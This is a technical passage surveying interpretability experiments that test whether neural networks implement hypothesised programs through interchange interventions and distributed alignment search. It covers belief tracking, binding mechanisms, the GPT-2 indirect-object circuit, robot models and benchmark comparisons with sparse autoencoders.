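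The scores are high in layer 10 at position 75, one or two tokens after the amount. They drop over the next four tokens and are high again at the final token in later layers. The experimenters conclude that Alpaca computes the truth values by position 75 and later copies them to the final token, where it produces its answer. They searched only every fifth layer, so layer 10 is only an approximate location.

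The evidence for the program itself is weaker. Alpaca might keep the bounds at their own positions, earlier in the prompt, and look them up when needed. The search would have missed them there because it began at the first digit of the amount. The swaps also can't distinguish a truth value from a number that determines it. If Alpaca stored how far the amount lies above the lower bound (2.20 dollars in the example) and later used only the sign, every swap would have the same predicted result. The subspaces have hundreds of dimensions, enough to hold such a number.

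On 1,000 inputs that Alpaca answers wrongly, the best score was still 0.71, which the experimenters took as a sign that Alpaca uses the same variables when it errs. But a part of the network that has no effect on the answer would also score well above zero on these inputs. Swapping its activations would leave the wrong answer in place, and because there are only two possible answers, the wrong one matches the program's prediction whenever the swap should flip the answer. Better evidence is that the scores on these inputs varied across layers and positions much as they did in the main experiment, with a correlation of 0.84.

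### Ordering IDs in stories about belief

When a task has more than two possible answers, the predicted result of a swap can be an answer that is correct for neither input. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) designed the experiments in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* around such predictions. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model is asked what a character believes a container holds. It is told to answer "unknown" if the character could not know. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model with 80 layers, was right about 95% of the time when the characters could not see each other. Each swap experiment used 80 pairs of stories, and the model had answered correctly on all of them before the swap.

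Their program gives every character, object and drink an ordering ID, which records whether it came first or second among things of its kind. The program works out what Carla believes the cup contains as follows.

1. At the position of each drink, it stores the ordering IDs of the character and the object together with the drink's own ID.
2. When the question arrives, it takes the IDs of Carla and the cup, finds the drink stored with the same IDs, and retrieves that drink's ID, "second".
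3. It uses this ID to find the second drink in the story and retrieves the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call steps 2 and 3 lookbacks. Each uses a reference held at a later token (the pointer) to find a matching reference at an earlier token (the address), and then copies the information stored beside the address. A transformer can do this with attention, which compares the current position with earlier ones and copies information from those that match.

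To test step 3, the experimenters used a source story with new drinks and the sentences in the opposite order. Carla now comes first and fills the cup with tea, so the answer to the same question is "tea". They then copied the vector at the last token before the answer from the source run into the base run. If this vector holds the answer itself, the model should output "tea". If it holds the ordering ID "first", the model should retrieve the first drink of the base story and output "beer", which is wrong for both stories.

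Both results occurred, at different depths. When the experimenters copied the vector from any layer between 34 and 52, the model consistently output "beer". When they copied it from layer 56 or later, the model output "tea" in all 80 cases. The last token therefore holds an ordering ID in the middle layers, and the model replaces it with the word a few layers later.

Further swaps tested the earlier steps. In one, the source tells the same story with its two sentences reversed, and the experimenters copy its vectors for "beer" and "coffee" onto the same words in the original story. If these vectors carried only the words, the swap would change nothing. But "beer" came second in the source, so its vector should now carry the IDs that match the question about Carla and the cup.

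| Vectors copied | Answer if the program is right | Layers where the model gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Characters and objects, with the drinks' vectors held fixed | beer | 20–34 |
| Both drinks | beer | 33–38 |
| Last token, if it holds an ordering ID | beer | 34–52 |
| Last token, if it holds the word | tea | 56 and later |

The layers follow the order of the program's steps. This is stronger evidence for the program than a high score for one variable would be, because each row tests a different link. At the last token, swapping only a learned subspace gave the same results as swapping the whole vector. The experimenters found this subspace by selecting from a fixed set of directions, whereas DAS learns a rotation.

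In some stories, one character can also see what the other does. If Bob can observe Carla, he knows what is in the cup, and the answer about him changes from "unknown" to "coffee". Copying the activations of the sentence about who sees whom from such a story produces this change in layers 10 to 23, and copying those of the question and answer tokens produces it after layer 31. In the layers between, the answer changes only when both sets are copied together. A lookback would produce this pattern, because replacing only the pointer or only the address leaves the two mismatched. Prakash and colleagues think the model retrieves the observed character's ordering ID, but say that stories with two characters aren't enough to confirm this.

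### Where the positional account stops

With only two drinks, a model can find the right one by position. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested whether this still works when a prompt contains up to 20 groups of related words. They considered three ways in which a model might find the answer to a question about a list such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea":

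- The *positional* mechanism stores the number of the group and retrieves the answer from that group.
- The *lexical* mechanism stores the word in the question, such as "Tim", and retrieves whatever goes with it.
- The *reflexive* mechanism stores a pointer to the answer word itself and retrieves that word if it is in the prompt.

To answer a question such as "Who loves tea?", the model needs something like the reflexive mechanism. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the vector for "Tim" can't contain anything about "tea", which comes later. The model can instead store a pointer to "Tim" at the position of "tea" and follow it when the question comes.

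Each pair of prompts makes the three mechanisms predict different words. Suppose the base is the list above with a question about Tim, and the source is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea" with a question about Ann. The experimenters copy the vector at the last token just before the model retrieves its answer.

| What the copied vector carries | Answer on the base |
|---|---|
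| Group 2 | jam |
| The word "Ann" | ale |
| A pointer to "pie" | pie |
| Nothing that the model uses | tea |

With 20 groups, Gemma-2-2B's answers matched the positional prediction when the copied position was near the beginning or end of the list. In the middle, that prediction accounted for only about 20% of its answers. The model relied instead on the lexical mechanism when the answer was the last word of its group, and on the reflexive mechanism when it was the first. Many of the answers that fitted none of the three mechanisms came from groups close to the predicted position, as if the model could locate the position only roughly.

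"Pie" is also the source's answer, so the model might output it because the swap copied the word rather than a pointer. To check, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the source's answer to "cod", a word that does not appear in the base. At the chosen layer, the model did not output "cod" after the swap, as expected if the swap had copied a pointer, which would have nothing to point to in the base. One layer later it did output "cod", so no other process was preventing it from outputting absent words.

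These results limit the account of belief tracking but don't contradict it. In the test with "beer" and "tea", both stories ended with a question about Carla, so a lexical lookup would have kept the answer "coffee". The model output "beer", so position outweighed the name. This seems to hold only for short lists, because the positional mechanism became less reliable in the middle of the list as the experimenters increased the number of groups from 3 to 20.

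They then wrote a program that combines all three. It gives each group i a score

Y_i = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex[i_L] · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref[i_R] · 1{i = i_R},

where i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. N is a bell curve around i_P whose width σ depends on the position, and 1{…} is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A higher score means a higher probability of answering with the word from that group.

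The experimenters compared the program's probabilities with the model's on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The full program averaged 0.95. A program that used only an exact position scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for assigning every group the same probability. Replacing the full program's bell curve for position with an exact position lowered its score to 0.85. Removing the lexical term lowered the score most when the answer came last in its group, from 0.94 to 0.75.

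The 0.95 is not an IIA, and it is easier to achieve than a similar IIA. Each target was an average over 150 swaps, so the program describes the model's typical behaviour but may not predict individual answers. The experimenters also fitted the weights and the width of the curve to the model's responses. There is broader support for the existence of the three signals, since the same pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. However, all the swaps copied whole vectors, so they show that the signals reach the same token but not that each has its own subspace.

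The mixture also changes with the prompt. When the experimenters put irrelevant sentences between the groups, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one became more diffuse. With 10,000 tokens of filler, almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list, except for the first group. The experimenters suggest this may help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

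### A familiar circuit in GPT-2

Finding a variable at the expected place does not show that the model uses only that place. Indirect object identification (IOI) is a good test because researchers have studied it closely in GPT-2. The task is to complete a sentence such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". In 2023, Wang and colleagues published a circuit for IOI, meaning a set of components and connections that carries out the task. They assigned roles to 26 attention heads, which are units that copy information between tokens, with several in each layer. In their account, some heads detect the repeated name, subject-inhibition heads use this information to steer the name-mover heads away from it, and the name movers copy the remaining name to the output.

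Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, tested two variables of this program by copying the outputs of the named heads between prompts. The output variable is the name that the name movers supply. The intermediate variable is the signal that the subject-inhibition heads send to them. The tests used 200 pairs of prompts for each of three random seeds, in three versions of the model:

| Signal copied | Unmodified GPT-2 | Circuit found in GPT-2 | Circuit after extra training |
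|---|---|---|---|
| From the name movers to the output | 0.995 | 0.985 | 0.995 |
| From the subject-inhibition heads to the name movers | 0.645 | 0.735 | 0.930 |
| From unnamed heads, as a control | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The second column comes from GPT-2 with its original weights. Every connection outside a circuit found by a standard search was blocked by feeding it activations from a different prompt. The third column comes from a version of GPT-2 that Senthil Kumar trained to produce the same outputs through far fewer connections.

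The control scores are near zero, so the predicted answer must differ from the original in nearly all of these pairs, and swapping a part that has no effect would score close to 0 rather than 50%. The score of 0.645 is therefore strong evidence that the subject-inhibition heads carry a signal that GPT-2 uses. But in more than a third of the pairs, changing this signal did not produce the predicted name. GPT-2's ordinary errors can't explain this shortfall, because it completes about 98% of these sentences correctly when choosing between the two names.

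The near-perfect score for the output variable is much weaker evidence about the algorithm, because the name movers supply the answer itself. Only the intermediate variable tests how GPT-2 chooses between the names.

The most likely reason for the lower score is that information about the repeated name also reaches the output by other routes. In unmodified GPT-2, those routes still carry information from the base input after the swap and can outweigh the copied signal. Closing many of them raised the score to 0.735. The circuit in that column has 61 heads, 36 of which have no role in the published account, so it could contain many other routes.

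The score of 0.930 is less informative about GPT-2, because the extra training changed the weights. Part of the gain may also come from the trained circuit being smaller, with a median of 24 heads. When Senthil Kumar cut the untrained circuit to the same number of connections, it could no longer do the task in two of the three seeds. In the third, it scored 0.845 on the intermediate variable, compared with 0.965 for the trained circuit.

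The published circuit therefore correctly identifies the signal and one place where it travels. A program in which only the subject-inhibition heads determine which name to avoid is incomplete for GPT-2, even if it describes the retrained model well.

### What, which and where in robot models

In the IOI experiment, a low score did not show what the other routes carry. Another approach is to test the same place in a network with several kinds of input pairs and see which variable fits all the results. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) does this for three open models that control robot arms: π0.5, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot. Each has a vision-language model that processes camera images and an instruction, and a second network, the action expert, that turns the result into movements.

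The program has three variables. The visual variable V records where each object is, the semantic variable S records which object the instruction names, and the geometric variable G is the location to reach for, so G = V(S). In the base input, an apple is on the left, a banana is on the right, and the instruction is to pick up the apple, so the robot reaches left. The table gives the direction the program predicts after each swap.

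| Source | Copy V | Copy S | Copy G |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: objects exchanged, banana requested | right | right | left |
| B: same scene, banana requested | left | right | right |
| C: objects exchanged, apple requested | right | left | right |

Each column has a different pattern, but no single row is enough to identify all three variables. In A, for instance, the source robot also reaches left, because the banana is now on that side, so copying the location changes nothing. Copying only the requested object makes the robot reach right, where the banana is in the base scene.

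A robot's movement isn't simply right or wrong, so the experimenters used a graded measure instead of IIA. If τ_o is the original path of the arm, τ_patch the path after the swap, and τ_ref the path when the instruction names the other object in the same scene, then

E = ⟨τ_patch − τ_o, τ_ref − τ_o⟩ / ‖τ_ref − τ_o‖².

Here ⟨…⟩ multiplies two paths coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. E is 0 if the swap has no effect in the direction of the other object and 1 if it moves the arm's path all the way to the reference.

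In all three models, vectors for the image in early layers matched the pattern for V, with effects close to 1 in A and C for the more important camera. The vector for the noun in the instruction ("apple" or "banana") matched S in early layers. In later layers, vectors at other text tokens matched G. Swapping them changed the reach in C even though the base and source instructions were identical, so these vectors contained information from the images.

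In the same test, copying everything that passes to the action expert at a single layer had almost no effect in A, where E stayed within 0.022 of zero. In B and C, copying at layer 24 of MolmoBot alone produced more than half of the full change. This fits G, but copying V and S together would give the same result, since the action expert could combine them into the source's location. The experimenters therefore copied smaller groups of tokens at the same depth. Copying the image, the noun or the full text had little effect in A, where copying V or S alone should have changed the reach, while B and C still showed large effects.

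The location of a variable depended on the model's architecture. In MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot, image tokens come before the instruction, so they can't attend to it and can't hold G. In π0.5, image tokens can attend to the instruction, and their vectors in the middle layers matched the pattern for G. The experimenters note that a variable may also exist in places they did not identify. When they swapped every connection to the action expert except the strongest ones, the robot's movement still changed noticeably.

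They also checked the location without swaps, by removing connections from MolmoBot. A version trained with only layers 23 to 25 connected to the action expert succeeded in 46.7% of 3,000 simulated tasks, compared with 46.9% for the original with all 36 layers connected. To test whether any layer would work, they adapted the original model to use a single layer. It succeeded in 44.5% of tasks with layer 24 and in 17.8% with layer 12.

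These results are better evidence for where the connection is than for the program. The swaps used 13 pairs of objects and two possible locations, and covered only the first moment of each task. G may be a position in space or the start of a plan to move the arm there, and either would produce the same pattern in the table. The program also has no variables for how to grasp an object or what to do after reaching it.

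## What does a score between chance and perfect mean?

Many alignments score well above chance but well below 100%, and such scores are hard to interpret. As Pîslar and colleagues ask, if 70% of swaps succeed, is the program mostly right, or could it be completely misleading? A score of 80% has at least four possible explanations:

- The network follows the program on most inputs and does something else on the rest.
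- The program is slightly wrong on every input.
- The program is right, but the search found only an approximation of the right subspace.
- The network makes mistakes on the task itself.

### Two networks with the same score

Suppose two networks always correctly add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10. The program adds X and Y first, so we swap the subspace that seems to hold X + Y between inputs. In network A, the subspace holds X + Y unless Z is 10. For simplicity, assume that every swap involving an input with Z = 10 fails. In network B, the subspace is slightly off, and 19% of swaps fail whatever the numbers are.

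| Base and source | Share of pairs | Success in A | Success in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z is below 10 in both | 81% | 100% | 81% |
| Z is 10 in one of them | 18% | 0% | 81% |
| Z is 10 in both | 1% | 0% | 81% |
| All pairs | 100% | 81% | 81% |

The program describes A perfectly on 900 of the 1,000 inputs and fails on the other 100, so the next step is to find out what A does when Z is 10. For B, it makes more sense to repeat the search with more dimensions, another starting rotation or a neighbouring layer. If the score doesn't rise, the program may be slightly wrong everywhere. A poor search would also spread the failures evenly, so the table can't show which is the cause.

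A network that makes mistakes on the task can look just like network A. If it gave the wrong sum whenever Z was 10, swaps involving those inputs might fail too. The investigator can rule this out by first removing every input that the network gets wrong without a swap.

### Average and worst-case agreement

Scientists often use models that are only roughly true. The ideal gas law is inaccurate for real gases but still useful for predicting and controlling them. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, extend the theory of abstraction to such cases. Exact abstraction allows no difference between the network's translated result and the program's, while approximate abstraction measures how large the difference is. In a simplified notation, with N_i(x) for the network's state on input x under intervention i,

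d(N, H) = max over i and x of dist( τ(N_i(x)), H_ω(i)(x) ).

The program H is an approximate abstraction of the network N, to within α, if the distance d(N, H) is at most α. Setting α to 0 gives exact abstraction. The researcher chooses how to measure distance to suit the purpose. If each swap counts as 0 when the final answer is correct and 1 when it is wrong, both of our networks are at distance 1 from the program, because a single failed swap makes the overall distance 1.

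Beckers and colleagues also define a version that averages over inputs but still takes the worst intervention. In our example, an intervention sets the subspace to its value on one source, and the average is over all bases. In network A, a source with Z = 10 fails on every base, so the distance is 1. In network B, the distance is 0.19 if the failures are spread evenly over the sources. IIA also averages over the sources, so both networks have the same error, 0.19.

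Another version counts only errors of at least a chosen size. If B's wrong sums were all off by one, and only errors of two or more counted, B's error count would be zero, although its IIA would still be 81%.

The worst case is not always the right standard. Beckers and colleagues point out that people often use an abstraction to leave out rare cases. Someone who sets a room to 70°F does not consider reaching that average by superheating one corner and freezing the rest. Their most general definition therefore weights each way of carrying out a high-level intervention by its probability.

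An average, however, depends on how many units are swapped as well as on which inputs are paired. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) compressed a 512-neuron layer of a digit-recognition network to 256 units. He then copied a random selection of these units from one image's run into another's, made the matching swap in the original network, and compared the answers. The two networks agreed on 98.4% of swaps when each unit had a 10% chance of being copied, but on only 55.9% when the chance was 50%. Even a network that kept 256 randomly chosen neurons from the original layer scored 95.4% at the 10% setting, so a high average may only mean that the swaps changed little.

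### Assigning different programs to different inputs

Pîslar and colleagues found intermediate scores in the middle layers of a GPT-2 model they had trained to add three numbers. Up to layer 4, the search found each of the three numbers separately. By layer 11, it found only the total. Between those layers, the sum of the first two numbers scored higher than the other two partial sums, but neither that sum nor any single number fitted perfectly. They suggest that at a given layer the model may have reached different stages of the calculation for different inputs.

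They therefore combine several programs into one by dividing the inputs among them. In their example, the combined program computes X + Y first if X is at most 3, Y + Z first if X is from 4 to 6, and adds all three at once if X is above 6. The last is the trivial program, which specifies no intermediate steps. The strength of a combined program is the share of inputs that it assigns to programs other than the trivial one. Here X is above 6 for 40% of inputs, so the strength is 60%.

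To find a good division, the method uses swap results for every pair of inputs:

1. For each candidate program, draw a graph with one node per input. The line between two inputs has a weight of 1 if the swap succeeds in both directions, 0.5 if it succeeds in one, and 0 if it succeeds in neither. With 1,000 inputs, this takes 999,000 swaps per program.
2. Choose a faithfulness threshold λ, such as 0.95.
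3. For each program, go through the inputs in order, starting with those that have the most successful swaps, and collect as many as possible while keeping the average weight at λ or above.
4. Give the largest collection to its program, remove those inputs, and repeat with the rest.
5. Assign whatever is left to the trivial program.

With a threshold of 1, the program would apply to 900 inputs in network A. If the failures in network B were independent of each other, the largest group with no failed swap would contain only about 20 of the 1,000 inputs.

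Raising the threshold makes the combined program more faithful but leaves more inputs unexplained. Pîslar and colleagues measured this trade-off at layer 7 of the addition model and at layer 10 of a second GPT-2 model, which they had trained to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)". At thresholds from 0.9 to 1, combined programs covered more inputs than single ones on both tasks. With perfect faithfulness, single programs covered at most half of the logic task's 64 possible inputs. A combination of the raw value of X with its value after the inner "not" covered 75%, and another combination reached 88%. At a threshold of 0.8, every program covered every input, so coverage could not be used to distinguish them.

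These figures are less impressive than they may seem. The threshold applies only to swaps between inputs assigned to the same program. If two programs covered 32 and 24 of the 64 inputs, the score would use fewer than 40% of all pairs. Strength also counts an input as explained when its program stores one of the original values, which means only that the network hasn't processed that value yet. The method assigns inputs to programs based on which swaps succeed, so the groups may not follow any rule that would predict where a new input belongs.

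### Sorting inputs by whether swaps succeed

*Bucketing the Good Apples* uses a similar graph but adds a test on new inputs, and it treats the failures as evidence about how to change the program. The procedure has four steps:

1. Keep only inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find a candidate alignment, for example with DAS.
3. Connect two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions, and search for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are connected. These groups are the buckets, and a final bucket holds the remaining inputs.
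4. Train a classifier to predict an input's bucket from its features, and test it on inputs that played no part in the sorting.

The experimenters first tried this on a GPT-2 model trained on a logic puzzle. Each input has six tokens, and three comparisons between them give three truth values, Q1, Q2 and Q3. The right answer is "(Q1 and Q2) or Q3". The experimenters pretended not to know this formula and started with a program whose only variable was the answer. At one place in layer 7, DAS found a direction for the answer with an IIA of about 0.78.

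Sorting the inputs produced two buckets, one where "Q1 and Q2" was always false and one where it was always true. Swaps succeeded within each bucket but often failed between them. We should expect this if the direction holds Q3 instead of the answer. When "Q1 and Q2" is false in both inputs, the answer equals Q3, so swapping one has the same effect as swapping the other. When "Q1 and Q2" is true in both, the answer is true regardless of Q3. Across buckets, a swap fails whenever the source's Q3 is false. Each of the three values is true half the time, so a direction that held exactly Q3 would score 81%, close to the observed 78%.

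The experimenters then added "Q1 and Q2" to the program as a separate variable. DAS found a nearly perfect alignment for it elsewhere in layer 7 and an imperfect one in layer 5. When they sorted the inputs again at the layer 5 location, the inputs separated by Q1, so they split the new variable into Q1 and Q2. The final program therefore has the full structure of the formula. The experimenters conclude that the model does not use the equivalent formula "(Q1 or Q3) and (Q2 or Q3)". Also searching for the variables of that formula, such as "Q1 or Q3", would compare the two formulas more directly.

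Their second case was the positional account of how a language model looks up related words in a list. With ten groups of words in the prompt, only 24% of input pairs were connected. The main bucket held mostly questions about the first three groups and the last one, while questions about the middle six fell outside it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had found the same weakness by plotting results for each position, but the sorting revealed it without anyone specifying beforehand that position mattered.

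The division also held on new inputs. Swaps within the main bucket had an IIA of 90% when a classifier selected its inputs by position alone, and 98% when a classifier used features of the model's activations. But the buckets show only where the positional program fails, and don't identify what the model does instead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' three mechanisms do explain the middle of the list, but their program blends all three on every input instead of assigning each input to one.

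The third case shows that a high IIA within a bucket can be misleading. The experimenters searched Llama-3.1-8B for a subspace that holds the language spoken in a city, training it to leave the city's other attributes unchanged when swapped. On new pairs, its IIA was only 14.3%. Sorting the cities produced an English-speaking bucket and a Spanish-speaking one, each with an IIA of about 98%, and a remainder where most swaps failed. The paper interprets this to mean that the subspace separates a few major languages but doesn't represent language in general.

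But a swap between two English-speaking cities should not change the language, so a subspace that does nothing would also succeed on nearly every pair in that bucket. Such a subspace could even produce the overall score. If 30% of the cities were English-speaking, 20% Spanish-speaking, and the rest spread over many languages, it would score about 13%. So the buckets are weak evidence that the subspace encodes even English and Spanish.

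### How to test a revised program

With enough freedom to divide the inputs and add variables, an investigator could make almost any program fit. One check against this is to use a separate baseline for each bucket, since an inert part can score far higher within a bucket than over all inputs. In the logic puzzle, the bucket where "Q1 and Q2" is true is uninformative because the answer there never changes. The other bucket is informative because an inert part would score only 50% in it. In the word-list task, an inert part would score about 25% in a bucket of four equally common positions, far below the 90% and 98% the experimenters measured.

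The rule that assigns inputs to programs should also work before anyone has seen the swap results, and the classifier is meant to do this. A new variable should predict more than the failures that suggested it. The variable "Q1 and Q2" passed this test when DAS found a separate place for it with a nearly perfect score. The investigator must also limit how flexibly the program can be matched to the network, because unrestricted non-linear maps can make almost any program fit, as a later section explains.

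Trying many revisions inflates the best score, just as trying many places in the network does. Asiaee recommends a standard correction, which divides the permitted chance of error by the number of candidates. Under his simple bound, estimating one score to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence requires 738 random pairs, and making the same guarantee for 20 candidates at once requires 1,337 pairs for each. If the investigator checks the results along the way and stops when they look good, the confidence intervals must be wider still.

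Even a perfect score may not identify a single program. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute whether exactly one of its two inputs was true. Two different programs fitted the network with an IIA of 1, in a total of 159 ways. When they repeated the search on many small networks, fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect match, though networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer matches than those trained on one.

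## Do learned subspaces isolate a variable better than neurons or sparse autoencoder features?

An investigator can use DAS to choose which part of the activations to swap, but can also pick individual neurons or use directions that another method found without targeting a particular variable. Such directions often come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each activation vector by adding up a few directions, called features, from a list that is usually much longer than the vector. Training uses unlabelled activations and penalises both poor reconstruction and the use of many features at once. Researchers hope that each feature will then represent one recognisable concept.

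A fair comparison needs the same network, variables and swaps for every method. Three benchmarks, two from 2024 and one from 2025, provide this.

### Changing one attribute and leaving the rest alone

A subspace that carries a city's continent should not also carry its language. *RAVEL* tests both halves of this requirement. The base prompt might be "Paris is in the continent of" and the source "Tokyo is a large city". Swapping the continent should change the model's answer from "Europe" to "Asia". The same swap on the base prompt "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French". The benchmark therefore has two scores:

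- *Cause* is the share of swaps that give the source's value when the prompt asks about the target attribute.
- *Isolate* is the share of swaps that preserve the base's value when the prompt asks about another attribute, averaged over the other attributes.

The final score is the average of the two. The data covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with four to six attributes. The experimenters used Llama2-7B, kept the entities and prompts the model handled best, and swapped activations at the last token of the entity's name.

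Each method was tested on new entities and, separately, on new prompt templates. The first test puts half of the entities in the training set and a quarter each in the tuning and test sets, using the same templates throughout, so a subspace for "country" has to work on cities that weren't used to train it. The second test splits the templates in the same proportions and keeps the entities the same, so the subspace has to work with unfamiliar wordings.

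Ordinary DAS trains only on the cause score, so its subspace is free to carry other attributes along. The experimenters introduced multi-task DAS, which adds a loss for each attribute that should stay the same. For an entity type with n attributes,

loss = L_cause + (1 / (n − 1)) · Σ L_isolate,

where the sum runs over the other attributes. They extended masking in the same way. Masking learns by gradient descent which neurons to swap, but leaves the neuron axes as they are.

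| Method | What guides the choice of features | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-task DAS | Results of swaps, both scores | 60.1 | 65.6 |
| DAS | Results of swaps, cause only | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task masking of neurons | Results of swaps, both scores | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| Masking of neurons | Results of swaps, cause only | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Adversarial linear probe | Attribute labels | 48.8 | 50.9 |
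| Sparse autoencoder | Attribute labels | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Whole vector | Nothing | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | Attribute labels | 39.5 | 39.1 |

The differences look larger when compared with the score of a swap that has no effect. Llama2-7B answered about 95% of these prompts correctly, so such a swap would get an isolate score of about 95% and a cause score near zero, for an average of about 48%. The autoencoder did no better than this, and masking neurons did only slightly better. For the language of an unfamiliar city, the autoencoder's isolate score was 91.8% and its cause score 5.0%, so its swap had almost no effect.

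Methods with similar average scores can also fail in opposite ways. On the past tense of unfamiliar verbs, ordinary DAS had a cause score of 92.0% and an isolate score of 11.9%, so it was copying nearly everything about the verb. Multi-task DAS had a cause score of 1.2% and an isolate score of 88.4%. Their averages are 52% and 45%, but neither method isolated the past tense. Multi-task training was more useful for unfamiliar cities, where it raised the isolate score from 51.3% to 89.8% but lowered the cause score from 73.0% to 57.1%.

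All five methods that learned from labels or swap results had trouble separating a city's country from its language, and its latitude from its longitude. The cause may be the model rather than the methods. If Llama2-7B computes the language from the country in a later layer, no subspace at the earlier layer can change the country without also changing the language.

This ranking is now largely out of date, since HyperDAS has beaten multi-task DAS on the newer Llama-3-8B. The 2024 comparison also put the autoencoder at a disadvantage. A classifier chose the autoencoder's features by how well they predicted the attribute, while masking chose its neurons by the results of swaps. As the birth-year experiment showed, the best directions for reading a property can be poor ones for changing it.

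### How much DAS can fit with arbitrary labels

Arora and colleagues asked how much of DAS's high score on their grammatical tasks came from its training. In the gender agreement task, for example, one group of sentences calls for "he" and the other for "she". The control version kept the two groups but replaced these labels with "dog" and "give". A language model would not normally choose between those words based on grammatical gender, so if DAS finds a direction that makes it do so, the effect comes from DAS's training.

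Each method was trained on 400 examples per task and tested on 100 others by swapping activations along a single direction. The score at each layer and position was the effect on the real task minus the effect on the control task. The overall score was the best position's score in each layer, averaged over layers and tasks.

DAS's score fell from 9.95 to 2.48 in the largest model, so at the positions where DAS did best on the real tasks, its control effect averaged at least 7.47, about three-quarters of the original score. The next table gives the adjusted scores for five sizes of Pythia model.

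| Method | 14M | 70M | 410M | 1.4B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 1.84 | 2.87 | 3.96 | 2.99 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 1.38 | 2.86 | 4.20 | 4.08 | 3.79 |
| Difference in means | 1.24 | 2.15 | 3.33 | 3.21 | 2.85 |
| First principal component | 0.54 | 1.05 | 2.07 | 1.87 | 1.50 |
| Random direction | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

DAS leads in the smallest model, but the probe beats it in every model with at least 160 million parameters. The difference in means, which is the average activation for one group of sentences minus the average for the other, also beats DAS in models with at least 1.4 billion parameters. Neither the probe nor the difference in means uses the model's output to find its direction, so they can't learn the arbitrary labels.

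However, subtracting the control score may be too severe. DAS learns a new direction for each set of labels, so its success with "dog" and "give" doesn't prove that its direction for "he" and "she" is an artefact. The control also keeps the sentences in their original groups, so DAS still needs a direction along which the two groups differ. The experiment shows that a large effect after a swap is weak evidence when the search could have produced a similar effect for words unrelated to the task.

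### Neurons, autoencoder features and rotations under one test

CausalGym didn't include sparse autoencoders, and RAVEL selected autoencoder features without using swap results. *MIB* addresses both gaps by training a mask on swap results for three sets of axes: the neurons, the principal components (the directions in which the activations vary most) and the features of publicly available sparse autoencoders. The mask receives the same supervision in each case, so the scores show which axes suit the variable best. MIB also tests DAS, which learns its own axes from that supervision, and a swap of the whole vector.

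The variables come from five tasks:

- In simple multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, the variables are the position of the correct option and its letter.
- The same two variables apply to school science questions from a test called ARC.
- In two-digit addition, the variable is the carry. With 17 + 25 as the base and 30 + 47 as the source, copying the carry should change the answer from 42 to 32.
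- In a smaller version of RAVEL, the variables are a city's continent, country and language.
- In indirect object identification, the variables are the position and the identity of the repeated name.

Before swapping any activations, the experimenters discarded examples that the model got wrong. At each layer they tried a few token positions and kept the best. The next table gives the IIA for Llama-3.1-8B at its best layer, in percent. The last row comes from *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (PSI), which repeated the test with random subspaces the same size as those DAS used.

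| Method | Position, colour questions | Position, science questions | Carry | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 91 | 84 | 65 | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| Neurons, with mask | 73 | 82 | 58 | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| Principal components, with mask | 74 | 83 | 56 | 74 | 54 | 57 |
| Autoencoder features, with mask | 65 | 67 | 55 | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| Whole vector | 68 | 72 | 45 | 62 | 53 | 57 |
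| Random subspace | 33 | 33 | 26 | 62 | 51 | 57 |

DAS scores highest in every column, beating masked neurons by 2 to 18 points. Autoencoder features score below masked neurons in every column. For the position of the correct option, they also score below copying the whole vector at its best layer, although they score above it when averaged over all layers.

The scores need to be compared with those of random subspaces, because swapping a part of the network that doesn't affect the output still gets many cases right. For the position variable, a third of the score comes from pairs of questions with different letters but the correct option in the same place, where the program predicts no change. For the city attributes, half of the prompts ask about an attribute that should not change, so a part with no effect scores 50%, plus a little more because some pairs of cities share the target attribute.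 The autoencoder's 57% for language is therefore no better than chance, and DAS's 64% for country is only about a quarter of the way from the random score to 100%.

The table leaves out the letter of the correct option because the letter is just the model's answer and copying the whole vector scores 100% on it at some layer.

Results for the smaller Gemma-2-2B mostly follow the same order. For the position in the colour questions, DAS scored 93%, neurons 84% and autoencoder features 65%. The carry was an exception, with DAS at 35%, neurons at 43%, and both principal components and autoencoder features at 44%. PSI reached 46% with a subspace of the same size as DAS's, so Gemma's activations contained a better subspace than the one DAS found. The arithmetic scores need some caution because they differ between versions of the MIB paper. The ones here are from the version that could be reproduced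 in the PSI experiments.

The methods differ even less on indirect object identification. MIB fixes the attention heads in advance and measures the squared error in the difference between GPT-2's scores for the two names, so lower is better. For the position of the repeated name, DAS scored 2.20, masked neurons 2.22 and the whole vector 2.45, compared with 16.19 for no swap. For the identity of the name, MIB reports 2.08 for DAS. The PSI experimenters got 2.93 when they reran it, slightly worse than the published 2.82 for copying the whole vector.

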